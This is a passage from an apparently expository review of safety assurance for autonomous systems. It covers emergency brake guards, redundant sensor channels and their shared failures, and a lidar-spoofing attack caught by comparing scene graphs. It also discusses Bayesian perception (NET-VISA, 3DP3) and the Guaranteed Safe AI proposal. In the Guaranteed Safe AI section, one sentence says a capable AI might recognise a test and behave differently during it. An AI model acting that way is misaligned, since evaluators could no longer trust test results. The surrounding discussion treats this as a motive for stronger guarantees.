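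A brake that looks ahead cannot guard against many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against side collisions at junctions. They also mention a study by the US road-safety regulator that sorted 5.9 million accidents by human drivers into 37 categories. Self-driving cars may also have kinds of accidents that human drivers do not. Some harm involves no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and a guard that can only stop the car cannot move it out of their way.

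A simple brake can also raise false alarms because, like the lidar monitor in Certified Control, it cannot recognise harmless objects. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, it stops the car abruptly for a cardboard box that the main system would have driven over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that braking hard for a nonexistent hazard is dangerous at high speed with another car behind. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and brake equally hard, and the driver behind takes one second to react, any gap of less than 20 m ends in a collision.

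The main system therefore has to plan around the brake. If a safe and efficient manoeuvre would trigger it, the planner must choose a worse one. An intermediate guard can help by changing lanes early, as a precaution, to avoid the box. The lane change is less disruptive than an emergency stop, but it is still unnecessary.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues report that the earlier design can substantially reduce a car's performance even when the networks make no mistakes, partly because the guard's only response is a full stop. In their design, when the guard rejects an action, it sends the planner the limits that the action would have broken, and the planner proposes another. The guard overrides the planner only if the new proposal also fails. They prove that the car's action is always safe if the guard never approves an unsafe one and always has a safe action to fall back on.

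The other change lets the guard use the lane boundaries that a network has found to tell whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. Safety standards forbid a guard from relying on output that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which they consider such reliance acceptable, and their main example is a lane detector that exchanges no data with the obstacle detector. The two detectors may still read the same sensors, so low sun could make both fail at once. The obstacle detector might miss a stationary truck while the lane detector places the lane boundary on the wrong side of it. The guard's lidar would detect the truck, but the guard might judge it to be outside the car's lane and not brake.

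### Several guards for narrow conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby report a more favourable view of emergency guards. Accidents begin in many ways, but only a few responses, essentially braking and swerving, are useful in the last second. A small set of emergency functions might therefore be enough, if engineers could show that the car would always choose the right one in time.

They propose giving each guard a very narrow operating domain. In dense traffic, a forward-looking radar with an emergency brake may work well. On a motorway, the guard should look further ahead with cameras, using conventional image processing, and reduce the car's speed instead of stopping it. Each guard could then be simple, and it should cause fewer false alarms because it has fewer situations to cover.

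A detector has to recognise the current conditions and select the matching guard. If it selects the slow-traffic guard on a motorway, the brake may act too late, so the detector is part of the trusted base. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough for a conventional program, or possibly for a learned one that can credibly be trusted. That seems right for telling a motorway from a city street, since a map and a position are nearly enough. It is less clear for light and weather, because a designer can only write a detector for conditions that somebody has identified as different. In the landing experiments by Li and colleagues, the network failed at a particular combination of sun angle and ambient light that the researchers had not expected to matter.

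### Two channels that fail together

Another way to protect against perception errors is to duplicate perception. Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same demand once in 100 million. But if 1% of the first channel's failures also defeat the second, both fail once in a million. The second channel's reliability in other situations then hardly matters, because shared failures account for nearly all the cases where both channels fail.

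*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for two separate channels on these grounds. Cars usually combine cameras, radar and lidar into one description of the road, so mud on the camera lens can affect the whole description. If a car can drive safely on cameras alone and also on radar and lidar alone, either channel can take over from the other. If each channel has a failure probability of 2 in 100,000, the paper calculates a joint failure probability of 4 in 10 billion, 50,000 times lower. *True Redundancy*, a web page from Mobileye, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS, describes a design with these two channels, each building a complete model of the surroundings.

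With two channels, engineers must decide what the car does when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, it misses few real dangers but reacts to the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it ignores most false alarms but misses every danger that either channel misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three channels and a majority vote, which reduces both kinds of error.

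They do not assume perfect independence. Their condition is that the probability of two channels making the same kind of error together is at most c times the product of their separate probabilities. If each channel misses a danger with probability p, the majority misses it only if at least two channels do. There are three pairs of channels, so the probability is at most 3cp². The same bound holds for false alarms, and for both kinds of error together it is

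6cp².

The target is one dangerous perception error per billion hours. If c is 1 and each channel makes one error per 100,000 hours, the bound is 0.6 errors per billion hours. Engineers can then test each channel separately on about 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion.

The argument for a small c is that the sensors' physical differences lead them to make different kinds of error. Radar works in bad weather but, unlike a camera, can react to irrelevant metal objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects while lidar detects objects that aren't there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that these false detections would make the car drive slowly in fog, so an unnecessary stop would do little harm.

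In the example with 1% shared failures, however, c is 100, so the bound for the same three channels would be 60 errors in a billion hours, far above the target.

### Scenes that are hard for every channel

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can justify a small c. They accept that combining different perception systems generally improves reliability, but the size of the benefit in a particular system is hard to estimate. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and all channels may fail on them together. They give the Cruise accident as an example, because it is doubtful that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car.

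Scenes that are hard for both channels make joint failures more likely, even if the channels have nothing else in common. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is hard, and each channel fails on 10% of the hard scenes and on no others. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 scenes, as before. Even if their failures on hard scenes are independent, both fail in 1% of those scenes, or one scene in 100,000 overall. That is 1,000 times the rate for channels whose failures are independent across all scenes.

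The physical argument is stronger for faults in sensing than for faults in interpretation. Mud on a lens has no effect on a radar. But a neural network usually interprets each sensor's data, and if none of the networks was trained on anything like the current scene, using different sensors may not help. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary evidence that separate networks can make correlated errors even when they use different sources of data. It did not test combinations as different as camera, lidar and radar, so it gives a reason to measure c but doesn't show what c is for a real car.

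Measuring how often the two channels fail together requires the kind of lengthy testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid. In 300,000 hours of testing, a channel that fails once in 100,000 hours fails about three times. If the second channel worked correctly all three times, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it shares less than about 63% of the first channel's failures. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures, or 30 million hours. To confirm that c is no greater than 1 for this pair, a fleet would have to drive some 30 billion hours, ten times as long as a direct test of the complete system against the target.

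A moderate claim is feasible, though, as Bloomfield and Rushby say. A limit of 1% on shared failures would make two channels together 100 times as reliable as one. They use diverse perception to reduce the demands on a backup guard, and this improvement is enough for that.

### Comparing scene graphs

Redundant sensors can also expose errors when they disagree, but comparing individual detections may miss a serious error. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, demonstrate this with an attack on lidar data. The attacker shifts the points on a vehicle directly towards or away from the car. Because the vehicle stays on the same line of sight, its outline still matches the camera image. In their tests, an attacker could shift a vehicle's apparent position by more than 40 m while the lidar and camera outlines still overlapped by more than 90%. A system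 that only matches outlines would accept the false distance, and the planner could then drive much too close to the vehicle.

Their remedy is to compare how the objects relate to each other. A scene graph lists the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as "the van is in front of the truck". For the camera, they asked a large pretrained vision-language model to build the graph from the image. For the lidar, a detector located the objects in three dimensions, and hand-written geometric rules supplied the relations. In the full proposal, the system makes two checks:

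1. It compares each graph with general knowledge about the physical world and rejects impossible scenes.
2. It matches the objects in the two graphs and looks for relations that appear in only one. It then has to decide whether sensor noise or an attack is the likelier explanation.

They describe one simulated scene in detail, with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck. Before the attack, the two graphs agreed. When the attacker moved the van in the lidar data, the van's relation to the truck no longer matched the one in the camera's graph, and the inconsistency was easy to find. They also examined several other scenes, some with real driving data. As far as they know, no earlier method had detected this attack using a single vehicle's sensors.

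The study establishes that such a check can work, but not how often it would raise a false alarm in ordinary traffic. A guard that stops the car would need a low false-alarm rate. The relations are also coarse. If the truck is 60 m away and the attacker moves the van from 20 m to 35 m, the van is still in front of the truck.

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's classification, this guard would be weakly assured at best, because both graphs depend on learned perception. If the same cause misleads both sensors, the graphs can match and still be wrong. For example, if camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian, she is absent from both graphs. Hallyburton and Pajic expect the comparison to improve security only if attackers cannot consistently compromise all the sensors at once. The symbolic form still helps engineers, who can read which relation failed and look for the cause.

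### What a simple guard saves and costs

A guard without learned perception avoids most of the difficulty with shared failures. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99.9% confident that the guard has no faults within its detection limits. Within those limits, an accident requires the main system to fail and the guard to have a fault. Any such fault has been there since the guard was built, so a hard scene does not make it more likely that the guard has one. It is therefore reasonable to multiply the two probabilities, which gives at most one failure in 10 million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby say that very strong claims are possible for guards that are probably free of faults. However, 99.9% confidence is hard to justify, even for a small program.

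The guard reduces the testing needed. By the 3/n rule, supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 for the main system takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, compared with about 30 million to support a rate of one in 10 million for the complete system. Engineers could also retrain the network without repeating the proof about the guard, but they would have to measure the network's failure rate again.

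This advantage is available only for hazards that the guard can detect, and the trade-offs grow with what it has to detect. The drone's guard needs the drone's position, which a conventional instrument can measure, but the drone has to stay inside its geofence. The lidar brake has to detect whether something solid is ahead, and the vehicle has a lower top speed and makes unnecessary stops as a result. To avoid stopping for vehicles in the next lane, the brake also needs lane boundaries, which Bansal and colleagues get from a network.

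Traffic rules are harder still to enforce with simple sensors. A lidar brake detects only obstacles, so it does nothing when the network mistakes a red light for green, unless another vehicle is already in the way. A tram on its own track can receive the stop command directly from a signalling system, but a car on an ordinary street has to find the light in an image.

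## Earthquake detection and 3D scenes: perception as inference in an explicit model

Most of the designs so far use a program, usually a neural network, that computes a description of the surroundings directly from sensor data. Advocates of probabilistic programming propose that engineers instead write a program that describes how the world produces sensor data, for example how an object at a certain distance changes a depth image. An inference algorithm then searches for the causes that best explain the real data.

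Bayes' rule connects the two directions. Suppose that one in ten scenes like the current one contains a pedestrian. This is the prior probability. If there is a pedestrian, the sensors produce data like those just received with a probability of 0.8, and if there is none, with a probability of 0.05. These are the likelihoods. The posterior probability of a pedestrian, given the data, is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64.

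A neural network might also output 0.64 for this scene, but nobody could tell how it had combined the rarity of pedestrians with the evidence in the image. In the explicit model, a critic can dispute each of the three numbers separately. If the car moves from a motorway to a school street, an engineer can raise the prior without changing the sensor model.

Russell, whose well-founded AI relies on programs of this kind, helped to build one that monitors the whole planet.

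### Events, arrivals and noise

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and a data centre in Vienna checks for violations using a worldwide network of sensors. Its software must work out which earthquakes and explosions caused the signals at roughly 120 seismic stations. The stations report many thousands of detections a day, up to 90% of them false, and nobody knows exactly how long a wave takes to travel between two points on Earth. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reports that the automatic system then in use missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant magnitude range, and that about half of the events it reported were spurious. A large team of analysts corrected its output.

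NET-VISA's model has four parts:

1. Events happen at random, about 4.6 times an hour worldwide, and each step up in magnitude makes them ten times rarer. For the location, 99.9% of the probability follows a map of past events. The other 0.1% covers the Earth evenly, to allow for explosions in unexpected places.
2. Each event can send 14 types of wave to each station. The chance that a station detects a wave depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. The arrival time is the time of the event, plus a travel time from standard tables, plus a random error.
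3. Each station also produces false arrivals at its own average rate.
4. Any arrival can trigger further detections in the tail of the same signal. These make up as many as half of all arrivals, and without this part of the model the program would invent events to explain them.

Arora and colleagues estimated most of the numbers in the model from historical data, including two and a half months of records that the analysts had corrected.

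To decide whether an event happened, NET-VISA compares the probability that the event occurred and caused certain arrivals with the probability that it did not occur and those arrivals were noise. The score is the ratio of the first probability to the second, and the program deletes any event that scores below one. Stations that detected nothing also affect the score, though classical methods typically ignore this evidence. Suppose two stations have arrivals that fit a proposed event, but three other stations would each have had a 0.9 probability of detecting it. The probability that all three would miss it is 0.1³, which reduces the score by a factor of 1,000.

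In his thesis on the system, *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, Arora calls this an open-universe model, meaning that the program has to infer how many events there are. A driving system built the same way would treat "there is another car" as one of its hypotheses. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, by contrast, sets no limit for a car that is missing from its list.

### Results against the older system

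The table shows the share of known events that each system found, taking the analysts' bulletins as correct. Arora and colleagues ran the first two comparisons, and the data centre ran the other two with its own criteria.

| Test | Events | Older system | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week in 2009 | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| Same week, events with all detecting stations on one side | 244 | 48.8% | 77.0% |
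| Three months in 2012 | 7,898 | 75.0% | 86.3% |
| Aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan | 1,078 | 69.3% | 80.0% |

NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the older system in the first test and 45% fewer in the three-month test. The comparison slightly favored NET-VISA because the older system does not let certain auxiliary stations start a new event. In the three-month test, about half of the events each system reported matched an entry in the analysts' bulletin. Some of the others may have been real, since that bulletin leaves out events that too few main stations detected. Arora and colleagues also used a bulletin from a denser network in the United States as the true answer. NET-VISA found 14.4% of the 132 events in that bulletin, while the analysts, using the same stations as NET-VISA, found 3.0%. Since January 2018, the analysts have used NET-VISA's list alongside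 the older system's.

The advantage was greatest where data were scarce, because the model's background knowledge matters more there. For example, only three stations helped to locate one small event north of New Zealand. NET-VISA placed it much closer to the analysts' location than the older system did, partly because the model's background knowledge includes how common earthquakes are in that area.

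This has both benefits and drawbacks for a system that has to detect secret nuclear tests. A site with no history of earthquakes gets only about a thousandth of the prior probability it would have if the model treated all places alike, so an event there needs about 1,000 times as much evidence to reach the same score. A clear signal can provide that much evidence. In the New Zealand event, each arrival that NET-VISA used raised the score by a factor of more than 2,000. But a small explosion at a quiet, remote site might produce only two or three arrivals, and then the prior could determine whether the system reports it. The 0.1% figure is explicit, so a government that thinks it too low can ask for a higher one and see how many more false alarms result.

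### What comes before the model

NET-VISA works from arrivals that conventional software has detected in the recorded ground motion. At each station, the software compares the signal's average strength over a short time with its average over a longer time and reports an arrival when the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. It then measures the arrival's time, direction and strength and labels the wave type.

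A wave that stays below the threshold never reaches the model. In the three-month test, 340 events, almost a third of NET-VISA's misses, lacked the two automatic arrivals needed for a match, so no improvement in the model could have matched them. *SIG-VISA*, a follow-up project, models the recorded signal directly because detections discard much of the signal's information.

The station software labels each arriving wave by type, but it often mistakes other waves for P waves, the fastest type. The older system fixes these labels early and cannot change them later. NET-VISA treats a label as one more measurement, with error rates that Arora and colleagues estimated from past data, so it can infer that an arrival labelled P was another type of wave.

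Engineers could treat a neural network's output in the same way, as the reading of an unreliable sensor. They would need a table of counts of right and wrong readings, like the one for the taxiway network. The method would then have that table's weaknesses, such as its dependence on representative images.

### Reconstructing a tabletop

A camera image depends on its causes in a more complicated way than the arrival time of a wave does. Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021), in *3DP3*, applied the idea to household objects on a table, using a camera that records depth as well as colour. Their program describes how a depth image comes about:

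1. Each type of object has a shape, stored as a grid of small cubes. The system learns it from five images of the object.
2. Each object in the scene either has a position and orientation of its own or lies flat against another object.
3. A graphics program renders the depth image that this scene would produce, as a set of points in space.
4. Each measured point either lies close to a rendered point or, with probability C, is an outlier that could be anywhere.

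The likelihood of a measured point is therefore

C/B + (1 − C) · k/(K·V),

where B is the volume of the whole scene, K is the number of rendered points, k is the number of those within a small radius of the measured point, and V is the volume of a ball with that radius. Multiplying these values for all measured points gives the likelihood of the whole image.

For real images, the search starts from positions estimated by DenseFusion, a neural network. The algorithm then makes random changes to the scene, such as moving a clamp or laying it flat on a box, and accepts or rejects each change based on how it affects the scene's probability.

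On a standard set of 2,949 real images with 21 types of object, the full method located objects to within 0.5 cm more often than DenseFusion alone for 17 types, equally often for one, and less often for three. At that tolerance, accuracy rose from 50% to 93% for a bowl and from 20% to 75% for scissors. The two methods were nearly equal at a tolerance of 2 cm, though, so the model mostly refined positions that were already roughly right.

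The differences were larger in 2,000 artificial images of difficult scenes, where the search started without DenseFusion. The table gives the share of images with an error below 1 cm, as a range across five types of object.

| Scene | 3DP3 | DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98–100% | 36–72% |
| Two objects stacked | 85–94% | 28–61% |
| Object partly outside the image | 60–100% | 1–30% |
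| Object partly hidden by another | 30–100% | 13–100% |

An explicit model can handle an object that is cut off at the edge of the image because the renderer cuts it off too. But Gothoskar and colleagues made these images with computer graphics, and such images probably suit a renderer better than real ones do. In both tests, the system also received the number of objects and their types. It ran about 20 times more slowly than DenseFusion, and its model allowed solid objects to overlap.

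Later work has reduced the computation required. In *Bayes3D*, Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues (2023) report a system that tracks objects faster than real time on a single graphics processor and needs far less training data than neural methods. They tried it on a robot arm at a table. *GenMatter* (2026) continues this research with generative models of matter.

### Letting the network propose

In the experiment with real images, DenseFusion proposed where to search, and the explicit model evaluated the proposals. A wrong proposal therefore need not produce a wrong result, which could answer the sceptic.

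A simple method called importance sampling shows how the correction works:

1. The network looks at the image and proposes a hypothesis at random, with probabilities that depend on what it has learned.
2. The program multiplies the hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and divides by the probability with which the network proposed it. The result is the weight of this sample.
3. After many samples, the share of the total weight that belongs to a hypothesis is the estimate of its posterior probability.

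Suppose that in the pedestrian example, where the right answer is 0.64, a bad network proposes "pedestrian" only 5% of the time. Each "pedestrian" sample has a weight of 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, and each "no pedestrian" sample has a weight of 0.045/0.95, or about 0.047. Twenty samples contain one "pedestrian" on average, so the total weights are 1.6 for a pedestrian and 19 × 0.047 = 0.9 against. Dividing by the proposal probability exactly cancels the network's bias, so the estimate is still 1.6/2.5 = 0.64.

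But it has done so only on average. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 samples contains a pedestrian, in which case the estimate is zero. With exactly one pedestrian, which happens 38% of the time, the estimate is 0.64, and with two or more it is at least 0.79. Averaged over many batches of 20, the estimate is only about 0.46, because the batches with no pedestrian lower it. This average approaches 0.64 as the batches grow.

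The program can therefore compensate for the network's error by running longer. It needs about 270 samples to reduce the chance of a batch with no "pedestrian" in it to one in a million. If the network proposes "pedestrian" only once in 1,000 tries, the program needs about 13,800 samples, and if the network never proposes it, no number of samples is enough.

Unlike camera frames, these samples are independent, because the program draws them with its own random numbers. Multiplying 0.95 by itself 20 times is therefore legitimate. The draws remain independent even if low sun makes the network's proposals worse.

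An engineer can also give every hypothesis a minimum chance of being tried, for instance by having the program ignore the network in 5% of its samples and choose evenly among all hypotheses. This works well with only two hypotheses, but then the program could evaluate both without the network. If a pedestrian on a street could be in any of 10,000 combinations of position and direction, each combination gets an average of five samples in a million this way, and the program needs about 920,000 samples to have a 99% chance of trying the right one through these random choices alone. The network is useful because it makes such a search unnecessary, so the system depends on it whenever time is short. The event E in the earlier bound on harm now includes every case in which the search ends before trying the right hypothesis, and engineers still have to measure how often that happens.

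3DP3 can correct some of the network's mistakes, but not all of them. It uses a different kind of sampling, in which the starting point stops mattering after enough steps, so a poor first estimate of an object's position only slows the search. But the main algorithm treats object types as fixed. If a neural detector supplies them and labels a mug as a bowl, the search will find the best position for a bowl. Gothoskar and colleagues can also infer the types from the model, and they recommend this when an object is almost completely hidden.

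NET-VISA proposes events using a hand-written rule that treats an arrival as a P wave from an event near the surface, calculates the event's location, and tries points within 5° of it. For the great majority of events, at least one arrival gives a starting point within 5° of the event. The program then keeps changes that improve the score, with few exceptions. Arora and colleagues found this search faster and more accurate than simple random sampling, but it can settle on an explanation that is good but not the best, and there is no theoretical guarantee that running it longer would help.

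### Surprise as an alarm

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other, so one of them can get a high posterior probability even when they all fit the data badly. Suppose a fallen tree lies across the road, but the model includes only "empty road" and "parked van", with equal priors. If the data have a likelihood of one in a billion under "empty road" and one in a trillion under "parked van", the posterior probability of an empty road is 99.9%. The problem shows up in the likelihoods, which are very low even for the better hypothesis.

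Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, base a safety argument on this sign. In their design, the system uses a model of its surroundings to predict each sensor's next reading. It makes a small correction when the reading differs slightly from the prediction, but treats a large difference as a surprise, and a second, slower program then looks for the cause. That program can discount a sensor's readings for a few frames, revise the model, or change the car's situation, for example by moving it into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles the cameras.

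In the street example, a car moving at 15 m/s is 16.5 m from a stationary pedestrian. The model predicts that the distance will be 15 m a tenth of a second later. If typical errors are 1 m for the prediction and 2 m for the sensor, differences of around √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 m between the two are normal. A sensor reading of 30 m differs from the prediction by 15 m, so the system would treat it as a surprise and would not let the planner use it as a reason to accelerate.

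Prediction could also have helped at Tempe. Jha and colleagues criticise Uber's tracker for updating its model of the scene without regard to the model's previous state, and suggest keeping several candidate models and favouring the one that predicts best. A cyclist usually moves with the traffic, while a pedestrian usually crosses it, so each new lidar reading of the woman's position would have been evidence against the prediction that she was travelling along a lane.

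The alarm can work even for objects that the system does not recognise. If an overturned truck blocks the view, the cars behind it vanish from the sensor reports, which is unexpected even if the network cannot identify a truck on its side.

Its weak point is an error that also affects the predictions. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that is blind to red cars. The sensors report no red cars, so the model contains none and predicts none, and the reports match its predictions until the collision. Similarly, a network that places every pedestrian 15 m too far away reports 31.5 m and then 30 m, exactly as predicted, when the true distances are 16.5 m and 15 m. A network that doubles every distance would be easier to catch, because it would report 33 m and then 30 m, and a stationary pedestrian would seem to run towards the car at 15 m/s.

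Whether the system can catch the neural network's mistakes depends largely on which data it compares. If it predicts the list of objects that the network will report, an object the network can't detect will be missing from both the prediction and the report, so the comparison will show no error. If it predicts raw lidar distances, a red car that reflects pulses at 20 m when the model predicts 60 m causes a large error, regardless of the network's output. Jha and colleagues leave the choice to experiment but expect the list of objects to be suitable, which would give up this protection.

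They propose to find persistent errors before deployment with a few million miles of simulated driving. Direct proof of safety would take far more, but an error that affects all red cars shows up often enough to be found in fewer miles. However, a simulator can reveal only errors that its artificial images trigger, so it may miss a fault that depends on how real paint reflects light.

The slower program also uses general knowledge to settle doubtful cases. Jha and colleagues claim that this can only make the model more cautious, which is too optimistic. It does so when the program adds a possible vehicle behind a truck that blocks the view. But when a camera reports a bicycle on a motorway, the program can reason that bicycles are forbidden there and that the "bicycle" must be a picture on the back of a van, which removes a possible hazard from the model. Uber's software relied on a similar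 assumption when it did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. The paper by Jha and colleagues is purely conceptual and includes no experiment on how often real sensors would raise the alarm or fail to.

### When the sensor model is wrong

An explicit model partly avoids the sceptic's objection that nobody can specify which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian at 30 m. This is because producing such images is easier than recognising them, as video games demonstrate. But inference also needs the probability of the image the camera actually recorded, which is much harder to get right.

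Suppose the model assigns the current data a likelihood of 0.01 if there is a pedestrian, when the correct value is 0.8, perhaps because its designers didn't consider people in dark raincoats. The posterior probability of a pedestrian then falls from 0.64 to 0.001/0.046, or about 2%. Taking more samples only brings the estimate closer to that wrong value, because importance sampling corrects for errors in the network's proposals but assumes the likelihood is correct.

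A common mistake is to count the same evidence several times. The likelihood in 3DP3 multiplies the values for all measured points, as if their errors were independent. Suppose a shiny surface distorts 20 neighbouring points, and each favours a wrong hypothesis by a factor of 1.3. If one reflection caused all 20 errors, together they deserve little more weight than a single point, but the model multiplies them to 1.3²⁰, or odds of about 190 to 1, which makes the system confident in the wrong hypothesis. Treating three frames with the same glare as three separate readings is the same error.

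NET-VISA makes similar assumptions, and Arora and colleagues checked some of them. They found that the travel-time errors of two wave types at the same station are correlated, but too weakly to do serious harm. The assumptions that events are independent and that each station's noise stays constant clearly fail. After the Tohoku earthquake, aftershocks near its source were five times as frequent as events normally are worldwide, and a large earthquake can raise the noise so much that most stations hardly detect magnitude 6 aftershocks. NET-VISA still found more of the Tohoku aftershocks than the older system did, so a model with assumptions known to be false can still help analysts. An assurance argument, however, needs a limit on how far those false assumptions can change the result, and these tests don't provide one.

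For colour images, researchers have used a neural network for part of the sensor model rather than writing it all by hand. Zhou (2023), in *3D Neural Embedding Likelihood*, calculates the likelihood from depth data and features that a neural network extracts from the colour image. The system is about as accurate as the best other methods on the same set of real household images and, according to Zhou, much more robust in difficult cases. But this network helps to judge hypotheses as well as propose them, so its errors change the answer and it is back in the trusted base. The geometry is still explicit, and a person can still check how the program handles one object hidden behind another.

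Both applications also suit an explicit model better than driving does. A seismic event is a point with a time, a depth and a magnitude, and the data centre can wait hours for a good answer. The first version of NET-VISA took four and a half days on one processor core to analyse a week of data. In the 3D scenes, the objects on the table were rigid and known in advance. A street contains people who bend and carry things, and objects that nobody has modelled, and the car has a fraction of a second to interpret them. Depth sensors make the task easier, because the distance to a solid surface follows from geometry. But depth data don't include the colour of a traffic light, so the car would also need a sensor model for the camera image, and at present that model would probably have to be learned.

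## Guaranteed Safe AI: the dispute over proofs about a model of the world

NET-VISA and 3DP3 rely on explicit models of narrow subjects, such as seismic waves or objects on a table. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call for a model that covers every safety-relevant effect of a powerful AI system. Their co-authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning. The group argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in such a system, because testers may overlook a dangerous behaviour and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. They say developers of systems above some level of risk should have to supply a quantitative guarantee.

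### World model, specification and verifier

The proposed guarantee has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system plans which power stations will run tomorrow. The world model describes how demand, generators and transmission lines behave. The specification requires the probability of overloading any line to stay below one in a million. The verifier checks each plan, and the grid operator uses only plans that pass. The AI system can remain a black box, because the proof is about its plan, not its internal workings.

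Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from level 0 to level 5. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model provably derived from the laws of physics is at level 4. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with a proven limit on the probability of failure at level 9. The two scales are separate, so a level 9 verifier could be used with a level 1 world model, which would produce a rigorous theorem about a simulator that may be wrong.

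### Where observations enter

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define the components formally. The AI system's policy takes all observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The world model is a function

(state, action) → a set of probability distributions over (next observation, next state).

Under this definition, the policy receives observations but never the true state, so a proof has to cover whatever the policy does with imperfect observations. This is more careful than the stop-sign proof, in which the controller received the sign's true position.

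The difficulty now lies in defining "observation". In the street example, engineers could define an observation as the camera image. The world model would then have to describe which images a street with a pedestrian can produce, and the verifier would have to analyse the network that reads them. The sceptic says nobody can do either task. Engineers could instead define an observation as the network's output, such as "pedestrian, 30 m". The verifier's task then becomes manageable, but the world model has to include the network's errors, which engineers have to measure and express as a perception contract or a table of error rates.

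In the proposal, observations determine the model's starting state and show when the model no longer fits. On the starting state, Dalrymple and colleagues write in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not tell us whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't provide. Such facts have to come from data and observations, with suitably cautious allowances for uncertainty. For a car or a robot, the equivalent facts are the positions of everyone nearby, which change every second.

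In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, the car uses neural networks for perception, prediction, planning and control. The world model covers the car's other components, other road users, the weather and the time of day, and is partly learned from data. They add that engineers can specify safety for the whole car even if they cannot specify correct object detection. But proving that the car meets the specification still requires some statement about how often, or by how much, the detector errs.

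The specification can also depend on a network, since Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using learned components to define concepts that are hard to write down. But if a network defines "pedestrian", the theorem guarantees safety only for whatever the network labels as a pedestrian. This is the same problem of wrong meanings that arose in the digit experiments, but here it affects the definition of safety.

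They also suggest that engineers may be able to model sensors at the highest level of rigour, where a guarantee holds in every possible world. That may be feasible for a claim about the device, such as that it erases its secret keys if somebody tampers with it, but not for a claim about what an image shows. If glare hides a pedestrian completely, the image can be identical to one of an empty street, and then no program can tell from the image alone whether the pedestrian is there.

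### The case against

A common objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while the physical world is only partly known. Engineers have no complete rules for how a human body or a city behaves, and even with such rules they could not measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Engineering models therefore yield estimates, and critics say that calling the result a guarantee overstates it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, makes a related argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He objects that with the three-part design, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why.

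His example is an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and that such a proof would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a more modest version, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems much more feasible, because the machine could compare each order with a list and would need no model of the human body. But it wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

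Moving a problem can still be progress if it becomes easier to solve. In the street example, the proof about the planner replaced a vague question about safe driving with a measurable one about distances. Moving the problem could also help with a power grid, where engineers know the equipment and measure its state with instruments. But when a neural network perceives the street, showing that the world model fits includes showing that the network is right, which was the hard part of the original problem.

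Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". They discuss them under fault avoidance, the strategy of building a system so carefully that it contains almost no faults. This requires a thorough understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for AI at present. The criticism only partly fits, because the verifier checks the AI system's actions, which doesn't require understanding how the system works. In that respect the proposal is closer to a guard. But a verifier that depends on a learned state estimate is an action guard in their classification, and they think such a system can't be assured unless it also has a backup that doesn't use learned perception.

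### Sound without being exact

Defenders of the proposal answer that a world model has to be sound rather than exact, meaning that what really happens is always among the possibilities it allows. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this to human behaviour, which nobody can predict precisely. The model can include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them.

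For example, suppose a car travels at 15 m/s and its brakes slow it by between 6 and 9 m/s², depending on the road surface. A pedestrian ahead may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. In the worst case, the car needs 18.75 m and 2.5 seconds to stop, and the pedestrian comes 5 m closer in that time. The car is therefore safe if it starts braking when the pedestrian is at least 24 m away. This conclusion is correct as long as the braking and the walking stay within their limits, even though the model predicts neither exactly.

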